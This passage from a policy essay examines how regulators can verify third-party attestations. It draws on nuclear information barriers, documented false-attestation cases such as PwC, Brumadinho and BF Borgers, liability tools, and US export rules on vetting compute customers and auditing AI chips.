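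An information barrier is a device that takes a measurement, compares it with an agreed limit and shows only a red or green light. It might test whether a plutonium sample contains less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, since a low ratio is typical of weapons material. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later designed one together.

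Neither side has reason to trust a device the other built. If the inspectors bring it, the host (the country that owns the warhead) will worry that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter. If the host builds it, the inspectors will worry that it shows green whatever is in the container. Testing it on known samples beforehand is not enough, because a hidden switch could make it give correct results in the tests and false ones in the real inspection. The inspectors also can't take it apart afterwards, since it may hold traces of the secret measurement.

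Random selection lets inspectors check the measuring equipment for tampering without learning the warhead's secrets. The two sides agree on a design, and the host builds, say, ten identical copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy to use on the warhead and which to take home and dismantle. The copies they take home have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets. The copy that measured the warhead stays with the host. The host has to decide which copies to rig before it knows which ones the inspectors will open.

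If the host rigs r of the ten copies and the inspectors open k of the nine they don't use, the host succeeds with probability

(r / 10) × C(10 − r, k) / C(9, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The first part is the chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy, and the rest is the chance that all the copies they open are honest.

| Copies the inspectors open | Host's best number to rig | Host's chance of success |
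|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% |
| 2 | 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |

Opening four copies is nearly as good as opening all nine, because a host that rigs one copy has a one in ten chance that the inspectors use it either way. Repeating the check helps much more than opening extra copies. If the inspectors open nine copies each time and the host has to cheat on five visits, with ten new copies for each, its chance of getting away with all five is one in 100,000.

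All of this assumes that the inspectors will recognize a rigged copy when they open one. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and a few malicious ones would be very hard to find. Designers therefore prefer simple electronics. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer, partly because nobody at the time would have thought to sabotage it for this purpose. The inspectors also have to seal and watch the chosen copy, or the host could swap it before the measurement.

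The green light gives the inspectors about as much information as an intermediary's "yes" gives a regulator. It is more credible because the inspectors helped to design the test, chose the device and took identical ones apart. A regulator could get some of this credibility if software did the vetting. It could agree on the program with the intermediary, read every line, and test copies on invented customers. It would still have to make sure that the intermediary ran the same program on real customers, just as the inspectors have to make sure that nobody swaps the device.

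Two differences limit the comparison. Plutonium gives off its own radiation, whereas a vetting program relies on documents that a customer may have forged. Vetting also depends heavily on human judgment, which a regulator can't check by ordering ten identical copies and taking nine apart, as it could with a device.

### Whether inspectors can keep customers' secrets

Security clearance exists to protect the state. Investigators look at an applicant's loyalty, debts and foreign contacts, the usual routes to espionage, and less at whether the applicant might later want a job at an AI developer. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets also faces a lighter penalty, at most one year in prison, compared with up to ten for leaking certain kinds of classified information. The failed prosecutions over the KPMG leak also showed how hard it can be to punish someone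 for passing on a regulator's confidential information.

View-only access doesn't solve this, because the most valuable secrets about compute customers are short enough to remember. An inspector could easily remember that a certain developer began renting 50,000 chips in March, and a rival might pay a lot to know that. A developer's code would be too long to memorize, but the intermediary doesn't have the code.

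The regulator can limit what any one inspector learns. One inspector could trace a customer's owners without knowing how many chips it rents, while another compares its usage with its stated business without knowing its name. Withholding the name protects the largest customers less, since anyone in the industry could guess who they are. Showing inspectors only usage records that are at least six months old would make the information less valuable to rivals, but by then a front company may have finished its training run. The regulator could delay access only for customers with long, clean histories and check new customers immediately. It could also bar inspectors from working for developers or cloud providers for two years, and give customers a right to compensation for leaks.

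Foreign customers, by contrast, see an inspector with a US security clearance as an agent of the government they want to keep out, and no secrecy agreement with that government will reassure them. Europe's overseer at the US Treasury is a precedent for a partial solution. The customers' home government could appoint someone to sit with the inspectors, watch which records they open, and block any search unrelated to the vetting rules. This observer should not be able to block a file from the random sample, because that would bring back the veto.

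Each additional inspector makes a leak more likely. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a given year, a team of ten has about a 39% chance of at least one leak over ten years, while a team of four has about 18%. The 0.5% is a guess, but the comparison is a reason to keep the team small. A small team is easier to bribe or befriend, though. A log of which inspector opened which file would narrow the list of suspects after a leak, and knowing this would discourage inspectors from leaking.

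Inspectors who return to the same office every year may also adopt the intermediary's point of view, or avoid findings that would make the next visit unpleasant. Secrecy makes this harder to notice because colleagues and journalists can't check the inspector's report against the files, so the report is, in a sense, another attestation without the underlying data.

A cleared inspector's attestation is better than the intermediary's own, as long as the intermediary neither chose nor paid the inspector. The regulator can test the inspector's work without seeing any records. It could send two inspectors separately to the same intermediary, each with their own random sample of 300 files. If one inspector finds problems in one file and the other finds them in 12, one of them is probably too lenient or too strict, because a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 300 if both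 applied the same standard. A third inspector could reread the 12 files to find out which.

The regulator could also publish how many files its inspectors requested, how many the intermediary refused to provide, how many the inspectors faulted, and how many passages the intermediary wanted removed from the report. None of these numbers identifies a customer. Such numbers would have helped the members of the European Parliament who couldn't read the report on Europol. Even a count of the requests that the inspectors couldn't verify would have given the members something to ask about.

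## False attestations: how they came to light and what liability did

A government can also accept an attestation without checking it and punish the signer if it turns out to be false. This costs little and exposes no records, so it suits a yes-or-no system, but somebody has to discover the falsehood first. Several well-documented cases from other fields show how that happened, how long it took and what the signers paid.

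### PwC's report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi

Regulators found that Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi had broken US rules by processing payments to people and businesses in Iran and Sudan. The bank had to hire an outside monitor and chose PwC (Gandel, 2014, *PwC fined for protecting bank that it monitored*). The report that New York's bank regulator received on the bank's past transactions was far more detailed than a "yes" or "no", but it differed from the one PwC had first written.

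PwC was 11 months into a 12-month job when its team learned that bank employees had been falsifying payment messages, such as by writing "Su#dan" so that software searching for "Sudan" would find nothing, according to Compliance Week. This cast doubt on all of PwC's work, because the bank had supplied the transactions that PwC was reviewing. PwC's draft warned that it would have investigated differently if it had known from the start. At the bank's request, PwC replaced the warning with a passage stating the opposite, according to the regulator's statement in *NY Regulator Hits PwC For Improperly Changing AML Report On Japanese Bank* (Burroughes, 2014). PwC also removed the English translation of the bank's instructions to its staff, which mentioned doing business with "enemy countries" of the United States.

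The bank paid New York $250 million in 2013 for the sanctions violations. The regulator learned only later that the bank had told PwC to hide information, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' court filing, *Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018). This was about five years after PwC changed the report. The regulator obtained the earlier draft and emails in which a PwC director seemed more concerned with pleasing the client than with an objective inquiry.

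In August 2014, PwC agreed to pay $25 million and to stay out of some consulting work for two years. The bank paid another $315 million later that year. Business Standard reports that PwC described its work as objective and impartial.

### The Brumadinho dam

In September 2018, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD signed a declaration that a dam near Brumadinho was stable. Brazil's mining regulator relied on such declarations. The dam, which held waste from an iron mine owned by the company Vale, collapsed on January 25, 2019, killing 272 people, including two unborn babies.

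The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group that tracks the case, says TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the dam fell short of the required stability factors and switched to a new and faulty calculation method instead of refusing to sign. TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility.

The declaration came into question four months after it was signed, because the dam failed. Establishing who is liable has taken much longer. In 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes and five of its workers with homicide, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021). The criminal trial of TÜV SÜD and Vale employees began in February 2026, and prosecutors in Munich hadn't decided by then whether to bring charges too, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). The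 Brazilian hearings involve 17 defendants and will run into 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). The Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation in late 2026 or early 2027.

About 1,400 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for 3.2 billion reais (around €600 million), according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026), published by their law firm, Pogust Goodhead. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court planned to hear technical experts and witnesses, according to the firm's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). More than seven years after the collapse, the court had not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD owes the victims anything.

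### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Facebook in 2012 to have an outside firm assess its privacy program every two years. Facebook hired PwC. In its 2017 assessment, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request.

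The FTC didn't learn from the assessment about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected the data of up to 87 million Facebook users between 2014 and 2016. Facebook had known since late 2015, but it isn't clear whether it told PwC, according to MIT Technology Review. PwC's conclusion may still have been defensible, because its job was to assess Facebook's controls against the FTC's order. The Daily Herald notes that PwC was not supposed to judge whether Facebook obeyed privacy laws in general.

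The FTC read these reports. In June 2015, its staff asked how the latest assessment had covered companies Facebook had bought, and received an answer about six weeks later, according to correspondence published by EPIC (2015). But a regulator can only ask about what it suspects, and nothing in an assessment of Facebook's acquisitions pointed to Cambridge Analytica.

In March 2018, about a year after PwC's assessment, newspapers revealed the scale of the data collection with the help of a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion fine, which a court approved in April 2020 (Protti, 2020, *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*), but PwC appears to have paid nothing.

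### BF Borgers

Between January 2021 and June 2023, the SEC received more than 1,500 filings that relied on audits or reviews by BF Borgers, a US audit firm. SEC (2024) found that at least 75% of those filings, which came from 369 clients, relied on work that broke auditing standards. BF Borgers's staff copied the working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. They also recorded planning meetings that had never happened. According to Mondaq, one employee used several usernames to sign off on all the papers for an audit within seconds.

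The SEC credits its staff's "painstaking work" but doesn't say what first made them suspicious. It brought charges in May 2024, 40 months after the start of the period it examined. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, a total of about $9,300 per filing. Both accepted permanent bans from auditing for SEC filings, without admitting or denying the findings.

These files would have fooled someone who only checked that the right papers were there. Comparing one year's papers with the next would have exposed the copying, and the signature times would have exposed the fake reviews. A regulator could run both checks by computer without learning much about any client.

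### Security scores and certificates

Military contractors that handle sensitive information report a security score, from −203 to 110, for their own computer systems. In October 2021, LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, reported a perfect 110. Government assessors examined its systems in February 2024 and scored them at −170, according to *Logged Out* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

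It took 28 months to discover the alleged false attestation and another 28 months to settle the case. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, about three quarters of the $682,000 it had received under its Navy contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The settlement resolves allegations, and no court has found LOGZONE liable.

An insider exposed a similar case at MORSECORP, a software company whose head of security sued it in January 2023 (Foley & Lardner, 2025). The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted these facts about the score and paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay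 $4.6 Million*.

Both companies attested to their own compliance. The Pentagon has since added private assessors to the scheme, which creates a risk that assessors won't do the work. A dispute in 2026 illustrates that risk.

Delve is a startup whose software helps companies obtain security certificates. Anonymous critics writing as DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company faked evidence and drafted the conclusions that supposedly independent auditors then signed. Corporate Compliance Insights reports their claim that 493 of 494 leaked security reports were nearly identical. Delve's founders deny the accusations (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026), and no regulator is known to have acted. If the allegations are true, Delve would be a good example of a lax intermediary, with the same false work in hundreds of files. Anyone who compared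 a few dozen of the reports would have noticed the repetition, but customers who each received only one could not.

### Why known cases mislead

Here are the four main cases and LOGZONE side by side:

| Case | What the regulator received | What was false or missing | How it came to light | Time from attestation to discovery | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi | Report by PwC | Warning about falsified payment messages | Regulator obtained an earlier draft | About 5 years | PwC $25 million; bank $315 million for the concealment |
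| Brumadinho | Declaration that a dam was stable | Dam allegedly fell short of stability factors | Collapse | 4 months | Munich court still considering TÜV SÜD's liability |
| Facebook | Privacy assessment by PwC | Misuse of up to 87 million users' data | Former insider and the press | About 1 year | Facebook $5 billion; PwC apparently nothing |
| BF Borgers | Audit reports in company filings | Audits copied from earlier years | SEC investigation | Up to 40 months | Firm $12 million; owner $2 million |
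| LOGZONE | Security score of 110 | Government scored it at −170 | Government repeated the assessment | 28 months | LOGZONE $507,144 |

The table can't show how false attestations usually come to light, because it includes only the ones that did. Suppose a country has 100 false attestations, and ten of them lead to a disaster. If investigators uncover nine of those ten, but only 5% of the 90 that do no visible harm, they will know of 13 or 14 cases. About two thirds of the known cases will involve a disaster, although only a tenth of all false attestations do.

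Tips cause a similar bias. An employee can report a false attestation only if someone inside the firm knows it is false, so the known cases probably overrepresent deliberate lies relative to careless mistakes. The average discovery time is also too short, because the table omits false attestations that are still undiscovered after 20 years.

The harm a bad compute customer does may also be much less visible than a collapsed dam. A front company could train a model, copy it abroad and cancel its account, and nobody would have reason to look at its file. The regulator should therefore expect to discover fewer false passes by accident than the mining regulator did, and rely more on samples and repeat checks like the one that exposed LOGZONE.

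### What the government has to prove

Suppose investigators discover that the trading company in the earlier example had a hidden owner under sanctions, and that the intermediary had signed "yes". The government's options depend on what the intermediary knew.

The general federal false-statements law covers lies to any federal agency, even when no public money is at stake, and carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the false statement was material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision. They must also prove that the speaker made it knowingly and willfully, which the Justice Department takes to mean knowing that lying was unlawful. The law would cover an intermediary that knowingly sold a false approval, but not one that sincerely believed the customer was acceptable because it had barely checked.

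A regulator can make laxity easier to prosecute by asking intermediaries to attest to their checks as well as their conclusion. If an intermediary signs only "this customer is eligible", carelessness may be a complete defense. But if it also signs "we traced every owner in the official registry" without having opened the registry, it has lied about its own work, whatever it believed about the customer.

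The False Claims Act requires less knowledge. It applies if someone knew that a claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. ComplexDiscovery explains that a contractor can be liable without a data breach, because the liability arises from the misrepresentation. It counts nine cybersecurity settlements for fiscal year 2025. In one of them, Health Net Federal Services and its parent company paid $11.2 million over allegations that included Health Net ignoring warnings from outside auditors and its own audit department. An intermediary that kept overruling its own analysts would be in a similar position.

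The False Claims Act also has stronger penalties for companies, which can owe three times the government's loss plus a fixed amount for each false claim. But it concerns claims for government money. A compute customer pays the cloud provider, and the customer or provider pays the intermediary, so the government may have lost nothing and the law may not apply. It could apply if the government paid for the vetting. A federal agency could also require customer vetting in its contracts with cloud providers. A provider that billed the agency while falsely claiming to vet its other customers would then risk liability. That requirement wouldn't cover providers without federal contracts.

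Export-control rules also prohibit false or misleading statements and certifications to BIS. BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving that the speaker knew the statement was false, and it can bar a company from exporting. Criminal cases require willfulness and can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anyone who has made a statement must also tell BIS if an important fact later changes, which would be useful when a customer's ownership changes after it passes vetting. But the rules cover only statements connected with export controls, so they would apply to compute vetting only if the government tied the vetting to an export requirement, as it does with some certifications for chip exports.

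The regulator can set its own standard for accreditation. It could suspend an intermediary for carelessness alone, as the SEC already can with accountants. The SEC's professional conduct rule covers repeated unreasonable mistakes and, in some circumstances, a single highly unreasonable one.

| Legal tool | What the intermediary must have known | Does it require a claim on public money? |
|---|---|---|
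| False-statements law | That the statement was false and lying was unlawful | No |
| False Claims Act | That it was false, or it recklessly ignored the risk | Usually |
| Export-control rules, civil penalty | Generally nothing | No |
| Export-control rules, criminal penalty | That its conduct was unlawful | No |
| Loss of accreditation | Whatever the accreditation rules require, down to carelessness | No |

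The realistic penalties for a lax intermediary are therefore export-control fines and loss of accreditation, while prison is mostly a threat to a corrupt one. This division is sensible, but proving corruption requires showing what particular people knew.

### Suspension and its side effects

The ban on BF Borgers took effect immediately, which protected investors but left the firm's clients without an auditor. SEC staff had to publish a statement, discussed by Cooley PubCo, on what the clients should do. Each client needed a new auditor, who had to re-audit any earlier years that appeared in new annual reports.

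PwC's suspension was much milder. Business Insurance's *PwC settles with New York regulator* reports that for two years, PwC's advisory business could not take on new work that required New York's regulator to approve it as an independent consultant or authorize its access to confidential bank information. PwC could still audit banks and help them comply with other rules. Bank of America alone had paid PwC $104.2 million in fees the year before, Gandel notes. The $25 million penalty was about a quarter of that.

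A large intermediary would be hard to suspend for the same reason a large audit firm is hard to ban. If a country bans one of its three accredited intermediaries, 10,000 customers may lose their approval at once, and the other two will need time to vet them. New York had also accused Deloitte of watering down a bank report, and in June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and take no new business from New York's banks for a year. If its suspension had overlapped with PwC's, banks would have had only two of the Big Four left for this work.

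The regulator could plan for this before it accredits any intermediaries. It could suspend an intermediary from accepting new customers but let existing customers keep their approval for a few months while they are rechecked, starting with those that rent the most computing power. It could also cap each intermediary's market share. The threat of a suspension is more believable than that of a permanent ban that would shut down half the industry, because the regulator is more likely to carry it out.

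The threat also weakens if firms can choose their regulator. In its 2018 court filing, New York's bank regulator alleged that Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi escaped its state-approved monitor by switching to a federal license, which it received eight days after applying. The bank was suing the regulator over its authority at the time. If several countries accredited intermediaries and accepted one another's attestations, an intermediary suspended in one country could similarly seek accreditation in another. To prevent this, the countries would have to agree to honor each other's suspensions.

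### What liability can't do alone

Liability supplies a penalty for false attestations, but the deterrence condition multiplies that penalty by the chance of detection, which has to come from somewhere else. New York had to obtain PwC's draft before it could fine PwC, and the government had to assess LOGZONE before anybody could sue it. The strongest case for relying on liability is that the intermediary knows its own work better than any inspector does. A firm that has to pay for false passes can decide which checks are worth doing, and the government doesn't have to write a manual or read any files. This would work well if the firm expected to get caught.

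Delay weakens the penalty further. At a yearly discount rate of 10%, a $25 million fine that arrives six years later is worth about $14 million on the day of the lie. The person who lied may also have changed jobs by then.

Small firms can escape most of the penalty because they can't pay it. Large firms can also avoid most of it by having a subsidiary sign. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified the dam, and the victims are now trying to make the German parent pay. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors behind Delve's reports worked through US shell companies. A regulator could avoid years of argument over whether a parent must pay by refusing to accredit a subsidiary unless its parent guarantees the penalties.

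Firms that signed a false attestation also tend to blame someone else. If Facebook never told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, PwC can say it assessed what it was shown. Delve says independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions on its customers, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). This defense is sometimes fair, because customers do deceive the people who check them. In December 2025, prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with misleading federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform and obstructing audits, according to the Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). The charges include hiding faults in the system from an audit, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged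 Misrepresentations* (2026). If the allegations are true, it would be odd to punish an auditor who made a proper effort to find those faults.

An intermediary's job is to check what customers tell it, so "the customer told us" can't be a complete defense. The regulator could accept it only for facts that the intermediary had tried to confirm from another source. The FTC's new order for Facebook takes this approach by requiring the assessor to gather its own facts and to test samples rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. The order also forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor.

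Punishing every false pass regardless of fault would avoid arguments over what the intermediary knew, but it could ruin honest firms. Suppose an intermediary does all its checks properly and five bad customers still get through. If the regulator opens 3% of its files, it will find 0.15 false passes on average. With a fine of $33 million for each one, the intermediary's expected loss is about $5 million per inspection. That is more than the $4 million a year the firm in the earlier example earned from vetting. Passing the loss on to 10,000 customers would add about $500 to the $200 cost of each check.

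Some good firms would leave the market instead. TÜV SÜD no longer offers dam safety inspections, and the same fear of liability could drive away certifiers with better records. The firms that stay have a reason to refuse every customer who looks slightly unusual, since the regulator fines them for wrongly approving a customer, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the customer. They may also spend more effort on paperwork that will protect them in court than on finding hidden owners.

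Fines that rise with fault are a better compromise. An intermediary that did its checks and missed something might only have to correct the mistake and improve its methods. One that skipped the checks would lose more than it had saved, and one that took a bribe would lose its accreditation and face prosecution. This requires the regulator to investigate each false pass.

### Signatures, records, bonds and rewards

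Personal signatures make that investigation easier. In a large intermediary, one employee may know that a customer's address is false while another knows who really pays the customer's bills, and each can truthfully deny knowing that the approval was wrong. A named person who signs for the whole check has to ask them both. No individual signed PwC's assessments of Facebook, but the FTC's new order required Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify the company's compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

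A firm might get a junior employee to sign and take the blame. Requiring two signatures would help. The analyst would attest to which checks she did, and a director would attest to whether anyone overruled her. The system must also ensure that the right person signs. BF Borgers's files contained all the required approvals, but one employee had entered them.

The case against PwC depended on an earlier draft, so an intermediary should have to keep drafts, internal warnings and messages with the customer, not only the final file. These records protect the analyst as well as the public. New York discovered the changes about five years after PwC made them, so a five-year retention rule might have been just too short. Ten years would be safer. Customers will reasonably worry about a leak of old files, but the intermediary could encrypt the files and give part of the key to someone else, such as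 a court.

The regulator can also punish missing records without proving that any customer should have failed the check. The SEC found, among other things, that BF Borgers failed to prepare and keep proper working papers. As with refused access, the penalty for missing records has to match the penalty for a false pass, or a corrupt intermediary will destroy the file.

Bonds let regulators collect penalties from firms that couldn't otherwise pay them. The intermediary deposits money, or pays a surety company to guarantee it, and the regulator can claim the money after a false pass. A $5 million bond would be more than enough to deter laxity, since a $2.1 million penalty was enough in the earlier example. If a surety charged 3% a year, the bond would cost $150,000 a year, or $15 per customer. A $33 million bond, enough to deter the earlier $1 million bribe, would cost about $1 million a year,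 or $100 per customer, and the surety would probably also demand collateral that a small firm doesn't have. The prices are invented, but they suggest using bonds to deter laxity and relying on prison and lost accreditation to deter bribery.

A bond should also stay in force after the firm closes. The regulator may need five years or more to discover a false pass, and an owner who can recover the money as soon as the firm closes has a good reason to close before then.

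Insurance is cheaper because many firms share the risk, but policies usually exclude deliberate fraud. A policy would therefore cover honest mistakes and some carelessness, but leave the regulator with nothing to collect after a bribe. Another possible benefit is that insurers charge careless firms more, but they have to know which firms are careless. If an insurer reads customers' files to find out, another private company sees the data. It could instead set premiums by how well each intermediary does on tests with planted customers.

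Whistleblower rewards are the most promising addition because they raise the chance of detection. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative. That law firm represented MORSECORP's former head of security, who received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. A former quality control manager started another case, in which a machining supplier paid $421,234 in December 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Both whistleblowers had jobs that let them see whether their companies were really doing the work.

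These rewards normally depend on a claim for public money, so they might not cover the vetting of compute customers. Congress could pass a separate law, as it did for securities in 2010. Under that law, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, whether or not the government has lost anything.

Rewards could also catch the intermediary that sold five passes, which random samples, planted customers and detention-style rankings mostly miss. Suppose three employees split a $1 million bribe and get about $333,000 each. If the firm has to pay a $33 million penalty, a 15% reward for whoever reports it would be almost $5 million. Even if the firm had only $5 million to pay, the reward would be $750,000, more than double a share of the bribe. Each of the three would have to worry that one of the others might report it. But the government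 would have to decide whether participants can collect. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and someone convicted for their part in it gets nothing.

Rewards might also lead an employee to wait for violations to pile up so that the penalty, and therefore the reward, is larger. The government could reduce this incentive by paying less for late reports. Sorting good tips from bad ones also takes staff, and even the case against MORSECORP took more than two years from lawsuit to settlement.

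A whistleblower will usually need to show someone a customer's records. The law should let employees take those records to a cleared inspector without breaking their secrecy agreements, and should punish intermediaries that retaliate. Without a safe official channel, people may publish what they have, as Delve's critics did with material from a leaked spreadsheet, and customers who did nothing wrong could lose their privacy. A reward only works if somebody other than the culprit knows about the wrongdoing, so inspection is the only check on an owner who handles a few customers himself and never lets an employee open their files.

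## Compute customers: current rules and proposed checks

US export rules already push companies to find out who uses advanced chips remotely. BIS issued two such rules in 2026. Both rely on companies to vet their own customers and give officials few ways to check that vetting.

### Chips sold to buyers in China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review of applications to sell certain AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. It had previously presumed it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what the seller must certify about supply and about who will use the chips. On supply, for example, the total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau can't exceed half that of the same chips received by US customers.

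The seller must confirm that no military or weapons-related user will get remote access. It must also ask how the buyer vets its own customers and pass the answer to BIS. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the seller must list every intended remote user that is based in, or whose ultimate parent company is based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

BIS therefore sees a description of the vetting and some of the customers' names, but not the ownership records. The buyer vets the customers and tells the seller, who certifies the result to BIS. The trading company with the hidden owner would be missing from the list if its papers listed a parent in Dubai. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, which leaves open how many it will check and how. It expects only about 100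 extra applications a year, so it could look at each one fairly closely.

Before each shipment, a US laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claimed. The lab may test a sample, which it chooses itself. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and every seller using that lab then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. This strong penalty gives sellers a reason to avoid careless labs. But the labs test only the chips, and no independent party does a similar check on customers.

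### Data centers with Chinese customers

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows that gap. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the data center will give a significant amount of computing power to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

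"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, a score for computing speed that the rule adds up across chips. Chips covered by the January rule score below 21,000 each, so crossing the threshold takes more than 570 of them. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data center or to a group linked closely enough to share work. A Chinese company could apparently rent 500 of these chips from each of ten unlinked data centers. If none of the ten had other Chinese customers, every operator could truthfully report being under the threshold.

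"Knowledge" covers more than what a company admits to knowing. Under BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a seller can't protect itself by avoiding information. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for. The November rule also tells chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. If a data center takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, it needs a license at that point. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get one.

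A company that finds that a customer has a Chinese parent and still wants the business has to apply for a license, so BIS learns about that customer. A company that finds no Chinese parent has nothing to apply for under this part of the rule. BIS then doesn't receive even a "yes", so it can't tell whether a data center checked all its customers or none of them. Officials will learn more in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where advanced chips now need a license regardless of who uses them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers have to file reports instead.

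The knowledge standard could also create a market for yes-or-no attestations. A data center could use an intermediary's "yes" as evidence that it did not know about a customer's Chinese parent, and a lenient intermediary's "yes" would work as well as a careful one's. BIS could counter this by treating the choice of an intermediary with a bad record as a warning sign.

No accredited intermediary exists yet. BIS had no system for accrediting outside auditors when Avellar and Grunewald published their paper in September 2026, and the November rule makes the companies themselves responsible for investigating. The closest existing arrangement is a program in which BIS approves individual data centers, which then keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule,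 not BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), so enforcing it may take more staff than BIS has.

### Private auditors who count chips

In March 2026, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald proposed that importers of certain goods should have to hire an accredited export auditor. BIS could, for example, waive the license for a shipment of AI chips if the importer used one. The auditor would visit data centers at random, check that the number of servers was right and examine a few closely. The proposal is meant to address smuggling. Grunewald cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

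One estimate is that a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months would require about 70 inspections a month per million chips. That is about 840 inspections a year. If they cost $2.5 million a year in total, each would cost about $3,000, and the total would be 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

A simple case shows roughly where such a number could come from. If the million chips were split equally among 140 data centers and auditors chose a site at random for each visit, 420 visits in six months would give any one site about a 95% chance of at least one. Real sites differ in size, and the estimate assumes that auditors visit those with more chips more often. This is sensible, but it leaves small sites less protected than average. If visits were strictly proportional to chip count, a site with 10,000 chips would have a 99% chance of a visit in six months and a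 site with 500 would have a 19% chance, so a smuggler who knew this would use the small site. BIS could set a minimum visit rate for small sites when it approved an auditor's plan, at some extra cost.

Inspectors also need to be able to tell when chips are missing. Prosecutors allege in the 2026 Super Micro indictment that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works. They also suggest a test that needs no visit. BIS would name a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A smuggler who had sent the chip to China would struggle to get it back in time.

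Aarne and Grunewald consider their cost estimate an upper bound, because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. But importers would hire the auditors, and an auditor can also cut costs by checking less carefully, as Gujarat's cheap auditors did. BIS could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees.

BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalize failures. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could set this up in two to five months. His summary doesn't mention officials repeating any inspections. Without repeats, BIS could find out whether an auditor had made its 840 visits, but not whether it had counted properly. Repeating 5% of the visits unannounced would mean 42 more a year, which would cost about $125,000 at the same price per visit.

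Candidates for the job include the Big Four accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. KPMG used stolen lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, PwC softened a report at a bank's request, and a TÜV SÜD subsidiary certified the dam at Brumadinho, which later collapsed. These firms have also done a great deal of honest work, but hiring a well-known firm doesn't remove the need for repeat inspections.

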